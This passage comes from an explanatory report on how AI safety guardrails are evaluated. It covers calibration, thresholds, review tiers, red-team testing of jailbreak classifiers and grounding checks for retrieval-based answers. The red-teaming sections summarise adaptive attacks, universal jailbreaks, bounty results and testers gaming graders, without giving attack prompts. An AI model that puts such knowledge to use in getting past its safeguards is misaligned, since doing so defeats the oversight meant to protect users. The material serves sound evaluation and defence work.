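Iris and DeepSeek are almost tied on F1 and on recall at the 10% budget, but DeepSeek has far lower recall at 5%. Its default verdicts already flag 8.6% of safe requests, so to meet a 5% budget the threshold has to rise into the cluster of scores near one. Reasoning does not explain every low figure, because Shieldstral writes only a one-word verdict and still has the lowest recall at both budgets. With more reasoning effort, recall at 5% was higher for gpt-oss-safeguard on requests and lower for Qwen3.8, although the two gpt-oss-safeguard runs also used different software. Iris's developers wrote the benchmark and its underlying policy, which may favour their model, but that would not explain why DeepSeek's recall nearly doubles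 from the 5% budget to the 10% budget.

### Weighing the two errors

A false positive budget ignores how bad a miss would be. An operator who can put a cost on each error can choose the cheaper action for each case. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm), and allowing it has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss). Blocking is cheaper when

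p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the guardrail should act whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1%. A precision of 8.3% can therefore be acceptable. In the example with 90 true and 999 false alerts, blocking all the flagged cases is better than blocking none if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio would not justify the threshold itself, because cases just above the threshold are usually less likely to be harmful than the average flagged case. How bad each error is also depends on the kind of harm, so a guardrail that scores each category separately can have a separate threshold for each.

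The rule requires a probability of harm, and a score between 0 and 1 may not be one. Even a score that was a correct probability on the test set will be wrong in traffic with a different prevalence of harmful cases. Suppose a case scores 90% on a test set in which half the cases are harmful, so the odds of harm are 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 0.1%, if only the mix of harmful and harmless cases has changed, the odds are 999 times lower and the probability of harm is about 0.9%. If the rule sets the threshold at 1%, the guardrail should let this case through.

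### Checking whether a score is a probability

A guardrail is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among verdicts given with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, which is the probability that the guardrail assigns to its own verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". They then calculate

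ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, N is the total across all bins, acc(b) is the share of verdicts in the bin that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. If a bin holds a fifth of all verdicts, and their average confidence is 95% but only 80% are right, the bin adds 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points, to the ECE.

Liu and colleagues tested nine guardrails on public benchmarks and found most of them overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. WildGuard classified a set of jailbreak prompts well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 34.9%. Newer models can do better. ResponseGuard's ECE was 4.3%, and Na reduced it to 1.5% with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one number chosen on held-out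 data before converting them to probabilities. This changes the probabilities but not the order of the cases, so it can improve a cost-based threshold but cannot separate tied scores or raise recall at a given false positive rate.

A useless guardrail can also have a low ECE. If 0.1% of cases are harmful, a guardrail that gives every case a 0.1% probability of harm has an ECE of zero but doesn't separate harmful cases from harmless ones. ECE weights each bin by the number of cases in it, so when nearly all traffic is plainly harmless, the few cases near the threshold barely affect it, even though their probabilities matter most.

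### Sending uncertain cases onward

Operators can also set two thresholds and send the cases between them to a person or a stronger model, as Kramár and colleagues did with their probe and judge. Both thresholds follow from the same reasoning as before, once review has a loss assigned to it too. Suppose the loss is 1,000 for a miss, 10 for a wrong block and 1 for a review, and the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability of harm, review has a lower expected loss than allowing the case when 1,000p > 1, and a lower expected loss than blocking it when 10(1 − p) > 1. The guardrail should therefore refer every case with a probability of harm between 0.1% and 90%. Without a reviewer, it would block everything above about 1%.

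Deferral helps if the guardrail is less confident in the cases it is likely to get wrong. ResponseGuard made errors on 17.2% of all cases. When Na had it defer the half with the lowest confidence, its error rate on the rest was 5.5%, which means that about 29% of its verdicts on the deferred half had been wrong.

A wider band gives reviewers more work, and when harmful cases are rare, most of that work is on harmless ones. For email, Bista and colleagues propose several tiers, each with a limit on how much legitimate mail it may catch. The strictest tier blocks automatically and may catch up to 0.5% of legitimate emails, while up to 10% may reach an analyst or a stricter tier. Their example is a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. The 10% limit would allow up to 4,950 legitimate emails a day into those tiers.

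The workload can also change sharply when the guardrail receives a new kind of input. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guardrail on the same cases in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. The training included a calibration loss, which penalizes confidence that is too high or too low, with a larger penalty for overconfidence. They then used held-out training data to choose a confidence threshold at which the guardrail would decide at least 80% of cases itself (its coverage). They kept that threshold for three new benchmarks, on agents' actions and on unfamiliar policies.

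| Benchmark | Coverage without calibration loss | Coverage with it | F1 on decided cases without it | F1 on decided cases with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34.1% | 73.3% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 41.9% | 78.4% | 79.9% | 67.2% |
| DynaBench | 40.7% | 75.9% | 85.4% | 82.3% |

Without the calibration loss, coverage fell to between 34% and 42%. An operator who had planned for 20,000 reviews per 100,000 cases would have faced 58,000 to 66,000. The version without the loss has a higher F1 on the cases it decides, but it decides far fewer cases, probably the easier ones. Pham and colleagues do not compare the two versions at equal coverage, so the experiment shows that the calibrated threshold kept coverage closer to the planned level on new inputs, but not which version makes better decisions.

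### How many cases a low error rate needs

Demonstrating a very low false positive rate takes many harmless cases. If the true rate is f, the probability of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless cases is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about 5% for f = 0.1% and n = 3,000. A test with no false alarms in 3,000 harmless cases therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. In general, zero false alarms in n cases supports a rate below about 3/n at that confidence level, so a claim of 0.01% needs about 30,000 cases without a false alarm. The cases must be a random sample of the harmless traffic, and near-copies of the same few messages do not count as independent.

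Published tests are often much smaller. Chu and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.2% for TWGuard on a test set of 665 prompts, 20% of them harmful. With 532 harmless prompts, that rate comes from a single false alarm, and the true rate could be as high as about 0.9% at 95% confidence. The test does show that TWGuard over-blocks less on this material than the strict version of Qwen3Guard, which raised 21 false alarms on the same prompts. It is much weaker evidence of precision in use. TWGuard's precision was 99.2% on the test set, but at the prevalence of about 0.2% in the chatbot prompts, the reported error rates would give a precision of about 53%, and a false positive rate of 0.9% would reduce it to about 19%.

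Recall is even harder to estimate, because it is measured only on harmful cases, which are scarce. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 3,000 interactions contains about three harmful cases. Even 100,000 interactions contain only about 100, and if the guardrail catches 90 of them, its true recall could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. Test sets therefore include extra harmful cases. This raises the precision measured on the test, so operators have to use Bayes' rule to calculate precision at the real prevalence.

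When harm is rare, the share of live traffic that a guardrail flags is an approximate upper limit on its false positive rate, and measuring it requires no labeled messages. This works because false positives cannot outnumber flags and almost all of the traffic is harmless. Anthropic's newer jailbreak guardrail flagged 0.05% of traffic in shadow deployment, so its false positive rate on that traffic was at most about 0.05%, even if every flag was wrong. The flag rate does not measure how much harm the guardrail missed.

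## How is a safety guardrail tested against people who try to defeat it?

The recall figures so far apply only if harmful cases don't change in response to the guardrail. But an attacker sees which requests fail and changes the next one, so a guardrail that stops 99% of a fixed set of attacks may still fail against one determined person. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and one who learns from each refusal should do better.

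### Why old attacks overstate protection

A fixed test set consists of known attacks, and developers have often trained their guardrails against them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests defences against instructions planted in an agent's data. The defences that did best on fixed attacks let few of them through, but let through up to 50% when testers adapted the attacks to each defence. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones covered a subset of 40 vulnerable cases.

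*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in two Anthropic models. Well-documented fixed attacks mostly failed, while adaptive ones succeeded far more often. Fixed sets of prompts can still find models that fail even without a clever attacker. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) ran 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gave a violating answer to 44% of them, and the two best closed models did so for under 1%.

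Testers' knowledge of the defence limits the strength of an adaptive test. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* therefore uses attackers who know which defence they face, and it identifies the one defence for which the budget did not allow an adaptive attack. A test can also give the guardrail information that it would not have in use. Stronger attacks would not have exposed this error in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), where the defence's benefit was statistically significant in three of four settings or in none, depending on which text the defence could read during scoring, while the attack, prompts, defence and judge stayed the same.

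### What testers count

The attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in a harmful answer, depends heavily on which attacks are used. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's first guardrail of that name, which is trained on examples that language models write from a list of permitted and forbidden content. The guardrail cut the success rate of a set of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of attacks by human testers, only about 14% succeeded against a safety-trained Claude model without the guardrail, partly because many testers had reworded the questions until they were no longer clearly harmful.

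Testers may also count how many questions on a fixed list a single attack can get the model to answer. An attack that works on nearly all questions in a field is called a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because making a weapon takes many steps. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. This calculation understates the danger of partial success, since an attacker can look elsewhere for the missing steps.

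The weakness discovery rate is the number of serious weaknesses found per thousand attempts, so it can be compared across systems that faced different amounts of testing. The time to the first success measures effort. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measures effort in expert hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time the institute's experts needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models, but that they broke every system they tested. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise describes a 40-fold difference in effort.

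A successful attack may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first attack left about 15% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half. An attack success rate that counts both as full successes doesn't reflect this difference in answer quality.

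All of these measures require a rule for what counts as a harmful answer. Anthropic's testers compare each answer with a list of key facts drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards, and usually count it as harmful if it earns at least half of that model's score. Sharma and colleagues describe a bounty programme that paid outsiders to attack a prototype. Nine of the 113 reports met this threshold on more than six of the ten questions. When an answer had to match the level of detail of the model without safeguards, no report succeeded on more than five. Sharma and colleagues say the most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading.

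Participants in that bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 estimated hours, but the prototype they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals, and the 4.4% figure comes from automated attacks on that version. Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public for a week. According to its report on the demo, four participants got past all eight questions on the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

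### Four versions of one guardrail

Cunningham and colleagues compared the 2025 design with three successors. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the prompt, while the 2025 design checked them separately. The two-stage version adds a first classifier that uses less compute, and the production version uses a probe as its first stage. Before testing every design except the production version, the researchers set thresholds so that the main classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Without a common flag rate, a version could look more robust only because it blocked more.

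A "high-risk" weakness is an attack that gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The paper gives the rates of these weaknesses per thousand queries, from 0.0187 for the 2025 design to 0.0051 for the production version. The table gives them per million, with exact 95% Poisson intervals calculated from the counts.

| Version | Test queries | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per million queries | 95% interval | Live traffic flagged |
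|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 0.050% |

The Poisson distribution describes how often independent rare events occur when their average rate is fixed. For an observed count of one, the lower limit is 0.025, the average at which one or more events would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 5.57, the average at which one or no events would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 0.198 million queries gives the interval in the last row.

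All four intervals overlap, which does not rule out a difference, but direct comparisons do not establish one either. If the production version were as weak as the 2025 design, a gap this large in its favour would still arise about 15% of the time, according to an exact test that takes both counts as given. The corresponding figures are 25% for the exchange classifier and 11% for the two-stage version. If testers had found two more weaknesses in the exchange classifier, it would have been almost level with the 2025 design. Pooling the three successors gives eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, and the chance of so large a gap in their favour if they were no stronger falls to about 4.5%. That is modest evidence that the newer designs as a group are stronger, but it does not show which one is best. The evidence would be weaker still if testers submitted variants of the same attack, because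 the finds would not be independent.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* stresses that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the production version, but this is weak evidence for its claim that the version is "substantially more robust." In 695,000 queries on the 2025 design, testers found only four jailbreaks that got answers to every question. At that rate, the 198,000 queries run on the production version would turn up none about 32% of the time.

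Discovery times don't settle the matter. The production version's only high-risk weakness took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the longest minimum time of any version. But the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single discovery time, even if all the weaknesses are equally hard to find. The one universal attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, and the four on the 2025 design took an average of 27 hours.

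The saving in computation is better supported because it does not depend on a few events. In the same comparison, the production version needed 3.5% of the extra computation that the 2025 design needed. An operator could choose it for that saving even without believing it is harder to defeat.

### What a flag rate on live traffic measures

In shadow deployment, a guardrail checks real requests but nobody acts on its verdicts, so the operator can see how often it would act before any customer is wrongly refused. The production version's flag rate of 0.05% comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. This rate is only an approximate upper limit on the false positive rate, because the flagged queries may include real attacks, although Anthropic's summary describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". If reviewers found 60% of a random sample of flagged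 queries harmless, the false positive rate would be about 0.03%.

Anthropic's summary also reports an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. That 0.38% was an increase in refusals measured on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and was not statistically significant. Compared with the 0.073% for the 2025 design in the table, the drop is about a third. The two intermediate versions flagged less traffic than the final one.

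A guardrail with a low average false-positive rate can still wrongly flag some users often. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Shadow deployment also can't show how people react to being blocked. Someone who gets an answer has no reason to rephrase the request, so the flag rate may change once the guardrail starts blocking requests.

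### Rules, testers and models

Anthropic changed the test for the last two of the four versions. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading lists, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid less for attacks that answered only some questions. Better instructions should make weaknesses easier to find, but testers may report fewer partial attacks because they earn less for them. The net effect on the discovery rate is unknown.

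Tester skill matters at least as much. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version. The bounty had found no universal jailbreak that matched an unguarded model's level of detail. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The reported hours of testing also depend on which participants the organisers count. Anthropic reports 3,700 hours for its 2025 demo, counting only the 339 people who passed at least one question, but all 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000 hours.

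The guarded model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. In comparing the first two versions, Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifier mostly determines robustness. The 2025 results support them. Safety training alone reduced the success rate of the human testers' attacks only from about 16% to 14%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. But the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 found that much of Fable 5's apparent advantage under one adaptive attack came from declining to engage. Under another attack, Fable 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 even among the prompts that it answered.

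### Tests by outsiders in 2026

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how quickly a good test result can become outdated. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a bounty of over 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak. An outside partner tried single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. However, the UK institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. SC Media, citing the system card (the developer's report on a model's tests), adds that the bounty comprised about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks.

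Within days of the release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken the model, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The government restricted access to the model, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew it from the public. The severity of the jailbreak is still contested. Anthropic describes it as potential, narrow and non-universal.

After restoring access, Anthropic proposed rating jailbreaks on a severity scale from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe with no change to the guardrail, because attackers' other tools improve. Three months after the first release, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak,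 the top level of the scale, which is a weaker claim than finding no jailbreak at all.

Fable 5's safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. The 0.05% figure for the earlier guardrail counts single queries, so the two are not comparable. If flags were independent, a 0.05% chance per query would produce at least one flag in about 1% of 20-query sessions. Fable 5's safeguards also cover far more, including most biology and chemistry requests, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block some harmless requests.

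Comparisons between companies need one tester and the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend to find an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every field tested cost $58, and one for cyber misuse alone cost $24. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a successful attack cost under $300. FAR.AI found no such attack on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These estimates assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise yielded about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

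The UK institute's testers also still get past the guardrails of major models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that they needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Such tests are most useful before a model is released, when testers need the developer's cooperation. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites reports in September that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models.

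## How is factual grounding measured, and how reliable are the checks?

Language models also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. An assistant that answers questions from a company's documents may add details that the documents don't contain, or change a figure while copying it. Most such assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program finds relevant passages, and the model receives them with the question and an instruction to answer from them.

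RAG makes invented content less common but doesn't eliminate it. Much of the research uses RAGTruth, a collection of almost 18,000 RAG answers from six models in which people marked the unsupported passages. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports that 9.3% of GPT-4's answers in RAGTruth contain unsupported content and that the share exceeds 50% for weaker models.

A grounding guardrail flags, removes or blocks any content that the passages don't support. Its recall and false positive rate can be calculated for single claims or for whole answers.

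### Support and truth

A claim is grounded if the source material supports it, whether or not it is true. For example, if a company's copy of a medicine leaflet is out of date, a grounding check passes an answer that repeats the old dose, even though that dose is now wrong. The check also flags a correct fact that the model learned in training if the leaflet omits it.

*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) measures grounding because a RAG system is meant to answer from the passages it retrieves. Grounding is also easier to check than factual accuracy, since the evidence is already in hand. But the check is only as good as the documents. A summary of the wrong patient's record can be fully grounded, so operators have to check separately that the search finds the right documents and that they are current.

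Ungrounded claims either contradict the source or add to it. If a medicine leaflet gives a dose of 5 mg and the answer gives 50 mg, the answer contradicts the leaflet. If the leaflet doesn't mention alcohol and the answer calls moderate drinking safe, the answer adds a claim. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had annotators label each sentence of an answer as supported, supplementary, contradicted or not mentioned. The first two labels count as faithful and the last two as unfaithful.

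If the source is right, claims that contradict it are almost always errors, but many claims that add to it are true and some are useful. A travel assistant that adds a correct tip about local buses does no harm, but a medical assistant that fills gaps from memory is dangerous even if it is usually right. A single recall figure for contradictions and additions doesn't show which kind the guardrail misses.

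The choice of categories can change the results more than the choice of checker. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes a grounding check for agents that investigate computer outages, with a separate category for "complementary" claims, which offer a further explanation that doesn't conflict with the others. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, 100 of 200 outputs counted as grounded, but only 18 did when Kamelhar treated complementary claims as unsupported.

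### From an answer to a score

Suppose a patient asks how to take a medicine, and the assistant replies: "This medicine lowers blood pressure. Take 50 mg once a day. Swallow the tablet with water. It can cause dizziness. Store it below 25°C." The leaflet agrees with all of this except the dose, which it gives as 5 mg. The standard check has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that can each be true or false. This answer has five.
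2. Find the passages in the source that bear on each claim.
3. Judge whether those passages support the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into one score.

RAGAS, a widely used toolkit for testing RAG systems, has a language model carry out the judging and calls the result faithfulness:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Unlike the scores in the earlier examples, a higher score is better here, so the guardrail acts when it falls below the threshold.

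Each step can introduce errors. Splitting "take a second tablet only if the first has no effect" can leave the claim "take a second tablet", which is dangerous advice that the leaflet doesn't give. If the search step misses the relevant passage, a supported claim looks invented. Support may also be spread over several passages. Bouke compared fact-checking models that read one passage at a time with models of the same kind that read the whole source, and the most accurate model was one of the latter.

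Splitting is still worthwhile, because a reviewer can't tell from a score for the whole answer which sentence to check. Bouke's own method measures how much the probability a language model assigns to each sentence falls when the source is removed. The probability should fall sharply for a sentence that draws on the source and hardly change for an invented one. Scoring each sentence separately raised the AUROC for finding unsupported sentences by 0.033 to 0.071 on three benchmarks, compared with giving every sentence the whole answer's score.

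### One wrong dose

The answer about the medicine has four supported claims out of five, so its faithfulness is 4 / 5 = 0.80. With a threshold of 0.75, the guardrail passes the answer, and the patient reads a dose ten times too high. The average gives equal weight to the dose and the storage temperature. Padding the answer with ten more supported claims would raise the score to 14 / 15 = 0.93 without correcting the dose.

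There are two common alternatives. A worst-claim score gives the whole answer the score of its least supported claim. A severity-weighted score weights each claim by the harm it could do if wrong, then divides the weight of the supported claims by the total weight. In this table, the claim about the dose has a weight of 10 and every other claim has a weight of 1.

| Way of combining | Calculation | Score | Verdict at a threshold of 0.75 |
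|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 / 5 | 0.80 | Pass |
| Worst claim | lowest of 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Block |
| Severity-weighted | 4 / (4 + 10) | 0.29 | Block |

Chen and colleagues label answers using the worst-claim rule, so one unfaithful sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful. A guardrail that uses this rule is more likely to block longer answers by mistake. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will block 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% of fully supported answers with five claims and 33% of those with 20.

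Severity weights avoid some of these false alarms, but somebody has to set them in advance, and the system has to recognise which claims are doses. A practical compromise is to apply the worst-claim rule only to a short list of dangerous claim types, such as doses, account balances and legal deadlines. All other claims are averaged.

Kamelhar's score also uses weights, but they reflect the type of evidence behind a claim. A claim based on a tool's output counts for more than one based on the model's inference. The formula is

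S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

where G, K, U and X are the total weights of the grounded, complementary, ungrounded and contradicted claims. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is meant to penalise contradictions. Setting it to zero raised scores by 0.04 to 0.06 in Kamelhar's tests, so it does have an effect. But because ρ can't exceed 1, a contradiction never lowers the score by more than an ungrounded claim of the same weight, and usually lowers it by less. With equal weights and ρ = 0.5, the answer with the wrong dose scores 4 / 4.5 = 0.89. If the leaflet had given no dose at all, the same answer would score 0.80.

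Kamelhar's system sends out any report that scores 0.80 or more, so the answer would pass in both cases. It sends reports that score from 0.65 up to 0.80 back for rewriting, and starts a new investigation for lower scores. The middle tier saves money because a rewrite takes one extra language model call, while a new investigation typically costs ten to a hundred times as much.

### Answers that say too little

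Faithfulness measures only the claims an answer contains. The reply "The leaflet has a section on dosage" makes one supported claim, so it scores 1.0 even though it is useless. "Please ask your pharmacist" contains no factual claim, so the formula gives 0 / 0. Kamelhar gives such cases a score of 0.5. An answer that lists the benefits of a medicine but leaves out the warning about pregnancy can do harm and still score 1.0.

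The original version of FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, has 1,719 examples (Google DeepMind, 2024). Each consists of a document, an instruction to rely only on it, and a request that needs a long answer. Several language models act as judges. To guard against evasive answers, they first disqualify any response that doesn't fulfil the request. They then count a remaining response as accurate only if the document supports all of it, so this benchmark also applies the worst-claim rule. The best model on the first leaderboard, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%.

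In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) replaced this version with Grounding v2, which has improved judges and is one of four parts of the FACTS suite. The other parts test what a model knows without sources, how well it uses a search tool and how it answers questions about images. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, runs the leaderboard and keeps some of the questions private so that developers can't train on them. The headline FACTS score is the average of all four parts, so a model can rise in the overall ranking just by knowing more trivia. An operator who wants to know about grounding therefore needs the Grounding v2 score.

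Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, deals with evasion differently on its leaderboard. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles to summarise and scores the summaries with HHEM, its hallucination detector. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate, so the leaderboard also shows an answer rate, the share of articles the model summarised. Vectara's ranking of the best 25 models included only those with an answer rate of at least 95%.

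A model can still lower its hallucination rate somewhat by refusing articles it would summarize incorrectly. If it would get 10% of the summaries wrong but refuses 4% of the articles, all from that 10%, its rate falls to 6 / 96 = 6.3%, and it stays eligible.

When Vectara introduced these harder articles in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the results suggest that general ability is a poor basis for choosing a model for RAG.

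The rates also include the detector's own errors:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%. A model with a true hallucination rate of 2% would have a measured rate of 4.5%, and one with a true rate of 10% would have a measured rate of 10.7%, so a fivefold difference would be measured as slightly more than twofold. Differences of a point or two between adjacent models on the leaderboard could come from detector errors, particularly if the detector is more accurate on some models' writing styles than others. Vectara also sells HHEM, so an independent check of the detector's results would make the ranking more convincing.

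### Three kinds of checker

The judging step can use an entailment model, a language model as a judge, or a probe. An entailment model is trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Given a passage and a claim, it returns a score for how well the passage supports the claim. It is usually smaller and cheaper to run than a language model judge, which is given the source, the answer and a question such as "Is any part of this answer unsupported?"

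Earlier grounding probes used the activations of the model that wrote the answer, so operators had to retrain them for every new model and couldn't use them with commercial models whose activations are secret. Rathmayr and colleagues instead have a second model, the observer, read the source, the question and the finished answer. Their probe averages the observer's activations over the words of the answer, at a layer near the middle of the network, and calculates the probability that the answer contains something unsupported. The observer doesn't generate any text, and a check with a 3-billion-parameter observer takes about 60 milliseconds on a data-centre chip.

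Several checks were tested on the same 2,700 RAGTruth answers, 34.9% of which contain unsupported content. For comparison, the table adds a rule that flags every answer.

| Check | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (entailment model) | 0.663 | 57.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters) | 0.661 | 23.9% |
| LettuceDetect-large (marks unsupported passages) | 0.864 | 79.2% |
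| Probe (observer with 14 billion parameters) | 0.894 | 76.3% |
| Probe and LettuceDetect-large averaged | 0.924 | 82.0% |
| Flag everything | 0.5 | 51.7% |

The most informative comparison is between the probe, which reads a model's activations, and the same model used as a judge. For each of the four observer models, the judge's AUROC was at least 0.166 lower than the probe's. Llama 3.1 did worse than chance as a judge. The activations evidently contain more information about whether an answer is supported than the yes-or-no verdicts do.

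The comparison with MiniCheck is less fair because the probe and LettuceDetect both learned from 15,090 other RAGTruth answers, labelled by the same annotators under the same rules. An operator with different documents should therefore expect lower scores from both. Rathmayr and colleagues mention that an earlier probe lost much of its accuracy on new datasets. They also used the test answers to choose the best of eight combinations, though they estimate that this added only 0.7 percentage points to F1.

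Scores also fall when errors are rarer. The probe's F1 was only about 40% on answers from the two models that produce unsupported content about 10% of the time. Part of that drop occurs because precision falls when errors are rare. If the probe's precision and recall were both 76.3% on the full test, the lower error rate alone would reduce F1 to about 52%. The remaining gap suggests that the probe is worse at checking the better models, which operators are more likely to use.

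Judges scored low in Rathmayr and colleagues' tests but did well in Bouke's. Rathmayr and colleagues used models of up to 14 billion parameters to check the whole answer at once. Bouke used a 14-billion-parameter judge to check one sentence at a time on a sample of 600 RAGTruth answers, and it was among the most accurate checks in the comparison. Bouke's own method, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.745 for single sentences. It was less accurate than the judge, but with a small scoring model it needed about a forty-seventh of the computation. It was weakest on questions with short answers, possibly because the scoring model had already learned the answer and gave it a high probability with or without the source.

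Researchers also use LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets that pair claims with source documents. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on three of these datasets and two from RAGTruth. The test also covered nine other kinds of failure, such as deception and prompt injection. With one generic question, Jev had a median AUROC of 0.886 across 31 benchmarks covering grounding and the other failures, so it generally ranked cases well.

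Jev's probabilities were much less reliable for setting thresholds. The median expected calibration error was 16.8%, because Jev's average probability didn't match the share of failures in each benchmark. An operator therefore can't reuse a threshold from one document collection on another. Guo and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on ten labelled examples from the new collection. This raised F1 where Jev had flagged too few cases, but lowered it by 2.5 percentage points on the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, so ten examples may be too few.

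### Invented errors and natural ones

Labelled errors are expensive to collect, so some benchmarks use deliberate ones. HaluEval, for example, contains wrong answers that researchers told a language model to write. Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ from errors that models made while trying to answer correctly, and tested the same detectors on both kinds of error. TRIVIA+ has 3,224 answers from three models, and its longest source is 94,000 characters.

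| F1 | HaluEval (made to order) | RAGTruth questions (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained on each benchmark | 99.6% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 as a judge | 82.5% | 61.7% | 69.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86.9% | 34.6% | 67.5% |
| Flag everything | 66.7% | about 30% | about 52% |

SelfCheckGPT has a model answer the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign that the model made something up. On the RAGTruth benchmark, this method was barely better than flagging every answer.

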